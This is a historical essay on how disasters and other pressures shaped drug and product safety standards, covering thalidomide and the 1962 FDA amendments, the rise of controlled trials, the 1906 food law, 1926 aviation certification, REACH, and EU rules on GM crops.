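Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany as a sleeping pill with no apparent side effects. By the late 1950s companies were selling it in 46 countries, and some doctors were recommending it for morning sickness. In November 1961 Widukind Lenz, a German pediatrician, announced that he suspected the drug was causing severe malformations, including missing and shortened limbs. Tantibanchachai, in *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)*, puts the number of affected babies worldwide at more than 10,000.

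Few of them were American. In 1960 Richardson-Merrell had applied to sell the drug in the United States as Kevadon, and the application went to Frances Kelsey, a physician and pharmacologist at the FDA. Under the 1938 law, the company could have started selling it after sixty days if the agency had not responded. But officials could delay a drug by asking for more data, and Kelsey did. She had noticed reports from Germany, where medical journals had linked long use to nerve inflammation. Because the company was recommending Kevadon for morning sickness, she asked for evidence that it was safe in pregnancy. The company still had no approval when news of the birth defects arrived, and it withdrew the application.

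The FDA's share of the credit is debatable. An article published by the Cato Institute (2024) points out that nobody, including the company, knew of the link with birth defects when it applied, and that the FDA learned of it at the same time as the public. Kelsey's questions kept the drug off the market long enough for doctors abroad to discover the harm. Ballentine still counts this as a success for the 1938 law, which let Kelsey withhold approval. But Helen Taussig, a cardiologist at Johns Hopkins whose work alerted Kefauver to the birth defects, was convinced that the American system would have let thalidomide through. The near miss can support either view, because the outcome depended on both the law and the official who happened to get the file.

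The United States was affected too, though less severely. Companies could at that time distribute experimental drugs freely to qualified investigators as long as they labeled them as experimental, according to *Orphans in the Market*, a history of drugs for rare diseases. While its application was pending, Richardson-Merrell sent more than 2.5 million thalidomide tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who gave them to about 20,000 patients. At least 207 of the patients were pregnant, and 17 later reported having babies with deformities.

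Kefauver gave the thalidomide story to the press in July 1962, hoping to revive his bill. Lenz had announced his suspicion eight months earlier, and many countries had banned the drug by March. Specialists and the manufacturer had known for months, but most of the American public had not. By Birkland's definition, thalidomide became a focusing event in the United States only when Kefauver went to the press. Political scientists call people in his role policy entrepreneurs. Signé describes them as using openings to get an issue onto the agenda, and Kefauver also did much to create this opening.

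Both chambers then passed the bill unanimously. Time's *Medicine* (1962) attributed the law's passage to the national shock over thalidomide rather than to Kefauver's three-year investigation. The historian Richard McFadyen wrote that without thalidomide there would probably have been no law. He made this claim in his introduction to the National Library of Medicine's *Theodore Ellenbogen* (1974), an interview with the government lawyer who had drafted most of the health department's drug bills.

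Kefauver did not get the law he wanted. In August, at the height of the scandal, The Nation's *Watering the Drug Bill* (1962) complained that the bill reaching the Senate floor would be much weaker than the one he had sought. Later that month, the newspaper article *Senate Approves Drug Safety Bill; Vote Unanimous* reported that senators had added authority to require tests on animals and had defeated his plan to lower prices.

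### Why a safety disaster produced a rule on effectiveness

The best-known part of the 1962 law requires companies to prove that their drugs work. Thalidomide did work, at least as a sleeping pill, so this requirement alone would not have kept it off the market. For the approval threshold, thalidomide was a reason to revise the estimate of L, the harm a bad drug can do. An effectiveness rule mainly addresses a different worry, that many drugs on sale are useless.

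By both Ellenbogen's and McFadyen's accounts, federal officials were proposing an effectiveness rule at least two years before most Americans had heard of thalidomide. Ellenbogen recalled that the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare, the FDA's parent department, had been considering such a rule long before Kefauver proposed any legislation. When the department's officials testified at Kefauver's hearings, they described ideas that the administration had not yet cleared, and Kefauver put some of them into his own bill. McFadyen suspected that the hearings had prompted the department to act, since its own broad drug bill dated from 1960. Ellenbogen insisted that the timing was a coincidence, but he was speaking twelve years after the law passed, about who deserved credit for his own work, so his account is not conclusive.

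FDA staff had also been moving toward such a rule. An FDA historian notes that in selected cases before 1962, the agency had decided that a drug could not be safe unless it worked. If a drug for a fatal infection does nothing, the patient dies of the infection. The same reasoning gives the effectiveness rule some connection to thalidomide. Richardson-Merrell had recommended Kevadon for uses including alcoholism, cancer, tuberculosis and poor schoolwork. If the company had been required to prove each claim, it would probably have dropped most of them, and fewer people would have had a reason to take the drug.

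This fits Kingdon's account, in which proposals exist before the problem that gets them passed. But Kefauver's price controls were just as ready, and they failed. One likely reason is that a legislator could present the effectiveness rule as protection against bad medicine, while changes to patent law had no obvious connection to birth defects. The drug industry also had more to lose from price competition. The evidence does not show which reason mattered more.

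Other parts of the law responded more directly to the scandal, including the authority to require animal tests and new controls on experimental drugs. Those controls addressed the practice through which 1,200 American doctors had received thalidomide. But the FDA had held some authority over experimental drugs since 1938, and Junod dates its first use of that authority to regulate clinical trials to 1961, the year before Kefauver went to the press.

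### What the two laws changed

| Part of the standard | 1906 law | 1938 Act | 1962 Amendments |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the company must show | Nothing before sale | Safety | Safety and effectiveness |
| When | No deadline | Before sale | Before sale, with trial plans due before tests on patients |
| If the FDA does nothing | The drug goes on sale | The drug goes on sale, usually after 60 days | The drug stays off the market |
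| Method | None specified | "Adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable" | For effectiveness, "adequate and well-controlled investigations" |
| How convincing | No rule | Enough to show that the drug is safe | For effectiveness, "substantial evidence" |
| Who tests and who checks | The company, if anyone | The company tests and the FDA reviews | The company tests, and the FDA reviews the results and oversees the trials |

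The 1938 Act made companies submit full reports of their safety studies, along with the drug's ingredients, manufacturing methods, samples and proposed labels. The government could refuse an application if the tests were inadequate or failed to show that the drug was safe, if the manufacturing process was unreliable, or if there was too little information to decide. In a dispute, therefore, the burden of proof was on the company. But an application took effect unless the government refused it within sixty days, a period it could extend to 180. Junod explains that the law presumed most drugs would reach the market and did not truly require approval.

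The Senate had passed a stricter rule in Copeland's separate bill. As Cavers describes it, the bill would have required a company to get an official finding in its favor before selling a new drug. Under the version that became law, the company could sell the drug if officials took no action.

The 1962 Amendments required the FDA to explicitly approve a new drug before it could be sold, which is still the rule. Under the 1938 law, an application was approved automatically if the agency didn't respond in time, so the FDA had to keep responding to the company to hold Kevadon back. Under the 1962 rule, Kelsey could have blocked the drug by leaving the application unanswered. The change gave companies a strong reason to supply whatever the agency asked for. It also removed the main penalty for official slowness, which is one source of the later charge that the law led to deaths.

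The new law also extended the FDA's control to clinical trials. Before starting one, a company had to give the agency a detailed plan, including the results of earlier studies and the investigators' qualifications. It then had to monitor the trial and report on its progress, and the investigators had to keep records of who received the drug. The FDA also lists better quality control in drug manufacturing among the new requirements.

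### Which of the claims hold up

Both disasters drew attention, but that attention led to new laws only when people who already had bills used it to promote them. Campbell and Copeland began using it within weeks of the elixir deaths. With thalidomide, nobody in the United States did so for eight months, and the birth defects did not help Kefauver's bill during that time.

Attention overcomes opposition to only some provisions. After the elixir, few people opposed safety testing, but patent-medicine makers and their allies still kept the FDA from gaining control of advertising, and apple growers still won a concession on the courts. After thalidomide, senators voted unanimously for drug safety but rejected the attempt to lower prices. In both years, measures passed easily when legislators could hardly oppose them without seeming to defend the drug that had caused the harm, while other measures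 faced much the same opposition as before.

The 1938 law addressed the cause of the disaster fairly directly, since even basic safety tests would have shown that the elixir was toxic. The 1962 law addressed only part of the cause of the disaster that preceded it, and added an effectiveness rule that officials had wanted for other reasons. A disaster may therefore be a poor guide to what the resulting law will contain, especially if Congress is already considering a bill on a related subject.

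The weakest claim is that nothing would have changed without the disasters. Congress would very likely have passed some food and drug law in the late 1930s anyway. The claim is more credible for 1962, because the bill was failing and several observers believed that only thalidomide saved it. But they were judging only its chances in that Congress. The health department had its own proposals, and Ellenbogen had already drafted the laws on food additives and color additives that Congress passed in 1958 and 1960. An effectiveness rule might well have passed a few years later without thalidomide, in which case the disaster only made it pass sooner.

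The best evidence for the catastrophe explanation is the safety-testing requirement of 1938. Reformers had spent more than four years on a bill that did not include it, and it appeared within months of the deaths. Congress might eventually have adopted the requirement anyway, since the American Medical Association had tried and failed to get federal review of drugs into the 1906 law and had since run a voluntary review of its own. But if Congress had not done so by 1960, Richardson-Merrell could have sold thalidomide without sending Kelsey an application.

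## How agencies, scientists and courts made controlled trials a requirement

The effectiveness rule of 1962 depended on an accepted way to find out whether a drug works. Researchers had been working on that method for decades by then, mostly for reasons unrelated to drug disasters. A common account instead puts the law first. In Undark's *How Tragedy Changed the FDA* (2026), an interview about the period, the speaker says that the new requirement "brought into play" the need for a method of showing effectiveness. After 1962, the FDA took almost eight years to turn the law's wording into a detailed rule that survived in court.

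### Why Congress could not have required such trials much earlier

In 1905, the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, which ran its voluntary drug review. Manufacturers paid a fee, the council checked ingredients, safety and advertised claims, and only drugs with its seal could be advertised in the AMA's journal. According to Junod, the council wanted to use clinical studies, but it could not afford them and the AMA did not authorize it to require them. It relied instead on the opinions of respected specialists.

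Comparing treatments was an old idea. In 1747 the naval surgeon James Lind gave each of six pairs of sailors with scurvy a different remedy, and the pair who ate oranges and lemons recovered. But doctors had no reliable way to make such comparisons fair, and few had the money or legal protection to run them on hundreds of patients. American courts tended to treat medical experiments as malpractice. In 1935 Michigan's supreme court accepted experiments as part of medical practice if the patient consented and the treatment did not depart too far from accepted methods.

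Doctors who choose which patients get a new drug tend to pick the healthier ones, which makes the drug look better than it is. Random assignment prevents this by leaving the choice to chance. The statistician R. A. Fisher had worked out the technique for experiments on plants by 1935. Austin Bradford Hill, a British medical statistician, spent at least ten years urging doctors to use it, but many rejected the idea.

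A shortage of streptomycin, a new drug for tuberculosis, gave Hill the opportunity to run a randomized trial. After the Second World War, the British government could afford only enough to treat 55 patients, according to *Urgently seeking efficiency and sustainability of clinical trials in global health*. Most patients would have to go without the drug anyway, so the Medical Research Council could justify choosing at random who got it. The results, published in 1948, left little doubt that the drug worked. American researchers had plenty of streptomycin and could treat their patients better, but their data were less conclusive.

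Most doctors were slow to follow Hill's example. *The use of controls in medical research* (Ross, 1951), cited by Junod, estimated that 45% of clinical trials had no control group. FDA scientists had published advice on trial design in the AMA's journal in 1944, but with a disclaimer that it was "an objective, a pattern, and not a regulation."

Congress could have required some kind of comparison in 1938, but few researchers would have known how to do one well. A requirement for randomized trials would have come ten years before the first one appeared in an English-language journal. Wartime poverty and a statistician's persistence made the method available, without pressure from a drug disaster or a regulator.

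### The wording of 1962

Senator Kefauver's hearings on drug prices turned to the quality of trials partly because companies defended their prices by citing the high cost of research, which led senators to ask what that research was like. William Goodrich, the FDA's chief counsel, later said the industry had "stepped right into the bear trap." He recalled that a company physician would hand out samples to local doctors, and one would write back that he had tried the drug on eight patients and they had all got along fine. Louis Lasagna, a clinical pharmacologist at Johns Hopkins, testified that adequately controlled comparisons of drugs were "almost impossible to find."

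The bill that the Senate Judiciary Committee approved on July 19, 1962, required "substantial evidence" of effectiveness but did not define it. The Kennedy administration called this inadequate. In August, with thalidomide in the news, the committee reconsidered the bill. It weighed allowing a claim only if most qualified experts thought the evidence supported it, but rejected that test because it expected experts to disagree about drugs much of the time. It kept "substantial evidence" but defined it as "adequate and well-controlled investigations" from which qualified experts could fairly conclude that the drug worked.

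This compromise reduced the number of experts a company had to convince but set strict limits on the evidence it could use to convince them. According to a 1964 book by Richard Harris, which Junod cites, the industry agreed to the phrase without fully understanding what it meant. The health department's lawyer saw its significance at once, remarking that it "gives us all kinds of power – especially the word 'adequate'".

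Thalidomide may therefore have affected the method the law required as well as its chances of passing, since concern about the drug was one reason the committee returned to the bill. But the committee did not get the idea of controlled trials from the disaster, because medical professors had been recommending them at Kefauver's hearings since 1960. One of them, Charles May, reminded the senators that collected impressions had given doctors "unbounded faith" in leeches for centuries.

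### Panalba and four thousand old drugs

For several years the new wording came with little explanation. Companies mostly learned what the FDA would accept when it turned down an application and explained why. FDA officials worried that they could not judge a trial's results neutrally if they had helped design it. They also knew less about running good trials than the National Institutes of Health and the Veterans Administration did.

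Drugs already on sale forced the agency to be more specific. The 1962 law also applied to drugs that the FDA had cleared on safety alone since 1938, and about 4,000 formulations were still on the market. The agency was struggling to keep up with new applications, so in 1966 it hired the National Academy of Sciences to review the older drugs. Thirty panels of six experts spent two years on the work. According to a summary by the U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, the panels judged about 7% of the drugs ineffective and a considerable number effective. Most fell in between, often because the evidence supported only some of a drug's claimed uses.

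One product that failed was Panalba, which the Upjohn Company had sold since 1957. It combined the common antibiotic tetracycline with novobiocin, an antibiotic that often caused rashes and liver problems. The experts found no good evidence that the combination worked better than either ingredient alone. In December 1968 the FDA announced plans to take Panalba and six related products off the market and asked Upjohn for any evidence in their favor.

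Upjohn offered 54 documents, many of them testimonials. According to the Sixth Circuit Court of Appeals ruling in *The Upjohn Company v. Robert H. Finch* (1970), the company also pointed out that 23,000 doctors regularly prescribed Panalba products and that patients had taken more than 750 million doses. The FDA found only three studies with even partial controls. One of them compared a related combination of tetracycline and novobiocin with tetracycline alone in patients with bronchitis. Nine of the 60 patients on the combination were having their first attack, compared with three of the 63 on tetracycline. First attacks probably clear up more easily, so the combination could have looked better even if novobiocin did nothing. A key table also omitted 20 of the study's 143 patients.

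Upjohn wanted a formal hearing at which it could cross-examine the experts. Delay was valuable to the company because the seven products brought in more than $30 million a year. At that rate, it sold about $35 million worth between the FDA's first notice and the appeals court's final order in March 1970. In July 1969 a federal judge in Michigan stopped the FDA from removing the products until the agency had ruled on Upjohn's objections, and a judge in Delaware did the same for another manufacturer's drug. Both judges were concerned that the FDA seemed to be making companies prove their case before they could get a hearing.

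If companies could demand a hearing for every drug, the review might have lasted decades. The 7% that the panels judged ineffective came to about 280 formulations, and the FDA eventually removed more than 1,000 drugs and combinations. The agency had also seen a long case fail after it took a doctor to court in 1965 over Krebiozen, a supposed cancer drug. The Milbank Memorial Fund reports that the case lasted eight months, nearly 200 witnesses told stories of miraculous cures, and the doctor was acquitted.

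In September 1969, the same day it published its final order against Panalba, the FDA published rules defining an adequate and well-controlled study. The rules changed what a company needed to show to get a hearing. Experts can testify for months about whether a drug works, but an official can usually tell from the file whether the company has a controlled study. If only controlled studies counted as evidence under the law and a company had none, there were no facts in dispute and no reason to hold a hearing. Junod writes that a company also needed positive results from at least two studies, a requirement the FDA has since relaxed.

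### What the courts changed

The Delaware court struck down the rules in January 1970 because the FDA had put them into effect without asking for comments. The agency then proposed similar rules, took comments from the industry and issued a final version in May. By then the Sixth Circuit had upheld the removal of Panalba, ruling that commercial success and wide acceptance by doctors were not, on their own, substantial evidence.

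The final rules required a study to state its objective, minimize bias in selecting patients and assigning them to groups, and explain how the investigators recorded and analyzed the results. It also had to use a type of comparison group that the FDA still recognizes, such as patients from the past. The September version had treated all other clinical evidence as irrelevant, but the May version allowed it to support controlled studies, though not replace them, and let companies apply for exemptions from some criteria. The court's insistence on comments probably made the rules more flexible and may have helped them survive the next lawsuit.

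The Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Association, the industry's trade group, filed that lawsuit. It had told the FDA that the criteria were sound for new drugs but wanted a lower standard for old ones, arguing that testing them all would waste resources and that there were not enough qualified investigators. In October 1970 the Delaware court upheld the rules, finding that Congress had intended "no double standard." The association's acceptance of the criteria for new drugs is evidence for the gradual-pressure explanation. Eight years after the law passed, the leading companies no longer disputed that controlled trials were the right way to test a new drug, and some had begun using randomized trials before 1962.

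The FDA lost some cases in court. In *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), the Fourth Circuit ruled against the agency, which had refused a hearing on Lutrexin, a drug it had cleared in 1952 despite its doubts. The D.C. Circuit ordered a hearing on Cothyrobal in 1975. But these cases were exceptions, and the procedure worked much as the agency had planned. By the end of 1971, the FDA had dealt with dozens of requests for hearings on old drugs and granted none.

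### Three explanations of the agency's motive

Caseload and lawsuits explain why the FDA needed a rule, but scholars disagree about what the agency was trying to achieve. In *Reputation and Power*, a history of the FDA published in 2010, Carpenter argues that the agency acted out of concern for its reputation with several audiences, including Congress, the public, scientists and drug companies. A former FDA employee who reviewed the book for the magazine Asterisk writes that a good reputation gave the agency "conceptual power", the ability to define terms such as "safety" and "efficacy" for everyone else. If Carpenter is right, the FDA would have chosen standards that leading scientists respected, and adjusted them when an audience whose support it needed objected.

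*The liberal state and the rogue agency* (Shorter, 2008) argues instead that the FDA wanted to dominate the industry. Shorter bases this on the agency's treatment of drugs for mood disorders from about 1955 to 1975. He argues that in this period it turned itself from a "cop" agency into a "regulatory giant" and acted against the public interest. According to a review of *Before Prozac*, his book on the same subject, the book portrays the drug companies as "hapless victims." An agency with this motive would be expected to read its powers as broadly as possible and avoid rules that limited its own discretion.

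The historian Theodore Porter proposed a more general theory in *Trust in Numbers* (1995). He argued that officials can rely on their own judgment when outsiders trust them, but tend to adopt numbers and fixed rules when they face hostile legislators, companies and courts, because a decision that follows from a rule is easier to defend than an opinion. One of Porter's main examples is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which developed formal cost-benefit analysis while opponents were attacking its projects. If the theory is right, the FDA would have written precise rules only when its judgment came under attack, and those rules would have restricted the agency as well as the companies.

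The timing fits Porter's explanation best. The FDA went almost seven years without defining a well-controlled study, then published a definition about ten weeks after the Michigan judge ruled against the agency. The Delaware court thought the two setbacks of 1969 had apparently led to the rules. The FDA's commissioner, Herbert Ley, was also under personal attack. Two congressional subcommittees had questioned him about Panalba that May, and Upjohn argued that his answers showed he had prejudged the case. Goodrich recalled that Ley was losing his job at the time over cyclamates, which are artificial sweeteners. The order Ley signed against Panalba relied on the argument that Congress had already specified what kind of evidence would count.

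Porter's theory doesn't explain why the FDA chose controlled trials. Upjohn's 750 million doses were also an impersonal number, and a rule based on sales would have been easier to apply than one based on study design. But Congress had ruled out a sales rule, and so had the scientists whose respect the FDA needed. The agency also used scientists to make its case. Academy panels did the review, and William Beaver, a clinical pharmacologist at Georgetown University, is credited with drafting the first version of the rules. Carpenter's explanation better explains the choice of method. It also fits the FDA's decision in the 1980s to give AIDS patients wider access to experimental drugs, since an agency concerned only with dominance or fixed rules would have had less reason to do so.

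The best evidence for Shorter's view is that the FDA refused every request for a hearing. A Cato Institute article likewise calls the agency's demand for new trials "a power grab by regulators", arguing that it came from regulations and not from the 1962 law. But the law itself defined substantial evidence as well-controlled investigations, and the 1970 rules accepted comparisons with past patients and did not require random assignment. The FDA also let outside experts judge the old drugs when it could have kept that power.

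Officials' practice of counting effectiveness as part of safety before 1962 is harder to interpret. Reason Foundation's *The Conquering Bureaucracy*, a review of Carpenter's book, describes how this let them ask whether a drug worked better than a placebo before Congress had explicitly authorized them to do so. This looks like an expansion of their power, but weighing benefits also let them keep risky drugs that saved lives. FDA commissioner George Larrick told Congress in 1964, in testimony quoted by the Cato Institute, that a dictionary definition of "safety" would have forced the agency to take insulin off the market.

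Psychiatric drugs, Shorter's own subject, are a further test. In *Pockets of Weakness in Strong Institutions*, Nachlis found that federal efforts to regulate popular psychiatric drugs already on sale were halting and mostly failed. This is hard to reconcile with the idea of a regulatory giant, although an agency can want to dominate an industry without managing to do so.

The evidence suggests that pressure from courts and Congress determined when the FDA wrote its rules and how specific they were, while the agency's standing with scientists helped determine which method the rules required. The rules increased the agency's power, but all three explanations would predict that, so it is weak evidence for Shorter's.

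### Did authority and methods advance together?

Junod observes that disasters increased the FDA's legal authority, but that the scientific methods for judging drugs "did not accelerate in tandem." *The Clinical Trial* (Chalmers, 1981) provides a way to check this, because it classifies treatment trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in selected years by type of control group.

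| Year | Number of trials | No control group | Randomized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1953 | 29 | 55% | 0% |
| 1963 | 35 | 54% | 9% |
| 1973 | 45 | 40% | 24% |
| 1979 | 35 | 29% | 57% |

Most of the trials published in 1963 must have been planned before the new law could affect them, so they show what researchers were doing when it passed. More than half had no control group, a share that had barely changed in ten years. Congress was therefore requiring something that much of the profession did not yet do, even in studies published in a leading journal. Junod's observation also holds for 1938, when Congress required "adequate tests" without defining them.

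Over a longer period, legal authority and trial methods look more closely connected. Most of the growth in randomized trials came after the 1970 rules. Robert Temple, who joined the FDA in 1972, remembered companies' submissions improving as everyone came to accept that a trial needed a hypothesis and a plan of analysis. Asterisk's reviewer credits the agency with making randomized trials standard in drug development. The journal figures are weaker evidence for this, because they come from a few dozen trials a year and include research unrelated to FDA approval. Funding for medical and scientific research had also grown, from $161 million in 1950 to more than $2.5 billion in 1968, and this would probably have produced more and better trials under any law.

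Better trials would have been less likely to change what doctors prescribed if no regulator had insisted on them. Chalmers describes the case of stilbestrol, a hormone that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriage. Five controlled trials found that it did not work, yet doctors kept giving it to hundreds of thousands of women a year for at least another decade. They stopped only after researchers reported vaginal cancer in some of the women's daughters.

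## Stronger standards without a disaster

The American drug laws of 1938 and 1962 both came soon after a disaster, so they cannot show whether legislators would have tightened the rules without one. Three other laws are a better test because none followed a sudden disaster caused by the products it covered, although people had been getting hurt in all three industries. The United States passed its first broad food and drug law in 1906 and began certifying civil aircraft in 1926, and the European Union adopted REACH, its chemicals regulation, in 2006.

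### Butter, whiskey and the law of 1906

In the late nineteenth century, cheap new foods were taking customers from older ones. Margarine competed with butter, beef shipped from Chicago with local butchers' meat, alum baking powder with cream of tartar baking powder, and blended whiskey with straight whiskey. Makers of the older products called the newer ones impure or dangerous and asked legislators to restrict them. *The Determinants of Progressive Era Reform* (Law and Libecap 2006) found little evidence that manufactured foods had poisoned many people. Government chemists had shown that sellers watered milk and stretched lard with cottonseed oil, but physicians disagreed about whether the new preservatives did any harm.

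These rivalries both produced and blocked bills. In 1892 the Senate passed a food bill that corn and hog farmers wanted to use against adulterated lard, but cottonseed oil producers stopped it in the House. By 1900 any wording of a food bill would have offended one of the two camps of baking powder makers.

Journalists helped to break the deadlock. In the autumn of 1905, *Collier's* magazine ran articles by Samuel Hopkins Adams on the alcohol and opiates in patent medicines, and in 1906 Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about filthy Chicago meat plants. Law and Libecap estimated their effect by comparing two Senate votes. In March 1903, 32% of senators voted to take up a food and drug bill, and in February 1906, 71% voted to pass a very similar one. In 1903, senators from states that made blended whiskey or a lot of patent medicine were less likely to vote yes, while the local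 strength of the Woman's Christian Temperance Union, a reform group, had no clear effect. By 1906, the temperance union's strength had a clear effect, and the presence of those industries no longer did. Senators from straight-whiskey states were about 40 percentage points more likely to vote yes both times.

The comparison is rough because voting to take up a bill is different from voting to pass it, and only three states counted as makers of blended whiskey. The Senate passed the bill 63 to 4 in 1906, so most of the senators the analysis counts as not supporting it must have been absent. President Theodore Roosevelt was also pressing Republicans to vote for it. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if the articles had made open opposition politically damaging.

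The journalists probably caused the law to pass when it did. They had less effect on its content, since the 1903 bill already covered patent medicines and required sellers to disclose ingredients. The harm they reported, including deaths, had been building up for decades, but attention to it came suddenly, as it does after a disaster.

As an evidence standard, the law was weak, since companies still had to show nothing before sale.

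### An industry that asked for inspection

In the early 1920s, anyone in the United States could build an airplane and sell rides in it without a federal license or inspection. Time's *Aeronautics* reported figures for 1922 from the Aeronautical Chamber of Commerce, the industry's association. Established companies operated half of the country's 1,200 civilian airplanes and had 12 accidents. "Gypsy" pilots, who bought old military planes for a few hundred dollars and flew wherever they found passengers, had 122 accidents. If they flew the other half of the airplanes, they had about ten times as many accidents per plane. The chamber had an obvious interest in this contrast, but it used the figures to ask Congress for regulation.

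Herbert Hoover, the secretary of commerce, wanted the same thing. In July 1921, his notes for a meeting with aircraft makers already listed inspections and pilot licenses, which he hoped would keep flying from getting a bad name as a stunt. He called aviation the only industry that wanted the government to regulate it. Lee (1984), in *Herbert Hoover and the Development of Commercial Aviation, 1921–1926*, calls this hyperbole because Hoover knew of other industries that wanted regulation. But Lee confirms that aviation's supporters wanted federal rules.

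Congress still failed to pass several bills. According to Downs, in *Calvin Coolidge, Dwight Morrow, and the Air Commerce Act of 1926*, aviation's backers could not agree, and defenders of states' rights objected to federal control. Downs argues that a February 1925 law made some kind of regulation inevitable. The law gave airmail routes to private contractors, which provided airlines with a dependable income and attracted large investors.

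The Air Commerce Act did follow a crash, however. On September 3, 1925, the Navy airship *Shenandoah* broke up in a storm over Ohio, killing 14 people (Air Force Historical Foundation, *3 Sep 1925*). Billy Mitchell, an Army general who wanted an independent air force, publicly blamed the government. Nine days after the crash, President Coolidge appointed a board under the banker Dwight Morrow to study aviation, and its report led to the Act the following May.

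The crash may well have affected the timing. But Coolidge had told Morrow in March that he might want him to look into airplanes, and he had another reason to hurry, because a House committee was about to report on aviation and he feared it would recommend a single department for military and civil flying. According to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Calvin Coolidge (1923-1929)*, Morrow's board published two weeks before the committee, which agreed with most of the board's recommendations. The crash is unlikely to have determined what the board recommended, since two separate inquiries reached similar conclusions and the loss of a military airship in a storm was a poor argument for inspecting civilian airplanes.

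Under the *Air Commerce Act of 1926*, the government could require full details of an aircraft's design, materials and engineering calculations before rating it airworthy. That was far more than Congress had asked of drug companies in 1906. But officials could accept reports from qualified people employed by the manufacturer. A refused applicant could demand a public hearing, and the refusal was invalid if the government missed its deadlines for the hearing and decision. Manufacturers got an official certificate on terms they could meet.

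### A hundred thousand untested chemicals

REACH had no such friendly sponsor. Since 1981, European law had required companies to test new chemicals before selling them, but it exempted the roughly 100,000 substances already on the market, which made up more than 99% of the volume sold. Governments could investigate old substances one at a time, but by 2001 they had completed only a few of these investigations. The exemption also gave companies a reason to keep using untested old chemicals instead of paying to test new and possibly safer ones.

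In 1999 the European Chemicals Bureau, an EU scientific office, checked what safety data were public for about 2,500 chemicals made or imported in the largest quantities. It found a basic set of data for 14%, partial data for 65% and none for 21%. By then Sweden, Austria and Finland, which had joined the EU in 1995 with strict chemical laws, were pressing for reform alongside Denmark and the Netherlands. The European Commission published its plan in 2001 and a draft law in 2003. Chemical companies, the American government and the leaders of Britain, France and Germany all objected to the cost. They won concessions, including much lighter testing for substances sold in small amounts, but the main rule, described in the regulation as "no data, no market", survived. A company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year may not sell it without registering it with safety data.

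REACH reversed the default for old chemicals and moved the burden of proof onto companies. For some new chemicals it was laxer than the old law, which had required testing from ten kilograms a year. Registration is easier to get than approval, because the European Chemicals Agency checks every file for completeness but examines only a fraction closely.

REACH does not appear to have depended on any single event. The backlog alone was not enough, because the United States had a similar one and did not change its law until 2016. Europe also had governments that already enforced stricter rules at home and could put reform on the EU's agenda.

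### Why producers and officials ask for more evidence

Producers sometimes ask for a test because they cannot otherwise prove that their product is good. Suppose that half of all pilots selling rides are careful and that passengers cannot tell which. A passenger would pay $10 to fly with a careful pilot and nothing for a careless one, so a ride with an unknown pilot is worth about $5. A careful flight costs $7 to provide and a careless one $3. Careful pilots lose money and quit, passengers realize that only careless ones are left, and the business collapses. If an inspection that only careful pilots can pass adds $1 to the cost of each flight, they can charge $10 and earn $2, so they have good reason to ask for the inspection.

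A firm could instead try to build a reputation through its brand, as Law and Libecap note Heinz and other food companies did. But a brand works best when customers can discover poor quality for themselves, and someone who eats a preservative for years may never learn what it did. Aviation had a further difficulty, because an itinerant pilot's crash could frighten an airline's customers too. A voluntary certificate would distinguish the airline from such pilots, but only a compulsory one would keep uncertified pilots from flying.

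Foreign buyers can create the same demand. Chicago's big meatpackers supported a federal inspection law in 1891 because it helped them sell abroad, although local butchers and cattlemen had wanted it partly to use against the packers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that outside audits of AI would let customers and investors commit with more confidence.

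Producers with this motive want a test just strict enough to reassure buyers. Time's *Aeronautics: The Industry* reported that manufacturers asked the Commerce Department for "greater liberality" a few years after the 1926 law, when aircraft were selling badly. They wanted cheaper medical examinations for private pilots and fewer formalities for student pilots, who were likely to buy airplanes. An industry's support for an official test therefore doesn't show that it will support a demanding one.

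Trade across borders gives firms a different reason to want regulation. By 1900 nearly every American state had its own food law. A Chicago wholesaler told Congress that following them all "requires a lawyer for each State", and that the city's merchants had been clamoring for a national law for ten years. A single rule saves money even if it is no looser than the average of the rules it replaces. It can also override the strictest of them, which some food companies hoped for. The desire for one rule therefore better explains why a standard becomes national or European than why it rises. How strict the common standard is depends on whose rule it follows. With REACH, the strict countries raised the standard for the others. In 2016 the main American chemical industry association supported a stronger federal law partly because states had begun to restrict chemicals on their own.

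Large firms may also gain from a rule because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. If testing a chemical costs $1 million, a company that sells 10,000 tonnes can recover the money by adding $100 to the price of each tonne, while a company that sells 100 tonnes would have to add $10,000. The large company might therefore welcome the test even if it produced no useful information.

Aviation fits this account best. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the safety rules that followed the 1926 law made it nearly impossible for traveling stunt pilots to keep their old planes up to specification. Manufacturers stood to benefit because cheap surplus planes competed with new ones. But that does not prove they supported the law for that reason, since they would also have wanted the stunt pilots gone to protect flying's reputation.

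Elsewhere the evidence for this motive is weak. In Law and Libecap's analysis, senators from states with large food manufacturers were not clearly more likely to support either bill. Among producers, only the makers of straight whiskey clearly raised support in both votes, and they were defending an older, more expensive product against a cheaper one. Harvey Wiley, the chief federal chemist, at first enforced the law in ways that favored straight whiskey, but his successors were career officials with few ties to industry, and the makers who had hoped for a lasting advantage did not get one. Europe's largest chemical companies fought REACH, so they probably did not expect to profit from it.

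Measurement can lead to stronger standards even when no producer wants them. An official list or a chemical test lets someone count what nobody has checked. Reformers can then quote the count, and officials who have published it can no longer say they were unaware of the gap. From 1887, Wiley's bureau published studies of how often sellers adulterated food. In Europe, the 1981 law required a list of every chemical then on sale, which later made it possible to count how many had not been tested. Counting the chemicals did not make them more dangerous, but a regulator who learns that it has no safety data on a fifth of the most widely used ones has good reason to think that testing them would be worth the cost.

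### Modified crops and mad cow disease

European rules on genetically modified crops are harder to classify. No such crop had caused a disaster, but mad cow disease may have made the rules stricter. British ministers had assured the public for years that beef was safe, but in March 1996 they announced that ten people had a fatal brain disease, probably because of exposure to infected cattle. The disease eventually killed 178 people in Britain. That autumn the first American shipments containing modified soybeans reached Europe, and officials again assured shoppers that expert committees had found no evidence of harm.

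From October 1998 to May 2004 the EU approved no new modified crops. In 2001 it limited approvals to ten years and required companies to monitor crops after release, and in 2003 it added stricter rules on labeling and tracing. Mad cow disease had given people reason to doubt reassurances from committees, though it had revealed nothing about the risks of modified soybeans. In terms of the approval threshold, passing the existing checks now inspired less confidence, which is a reason to make them stricter.

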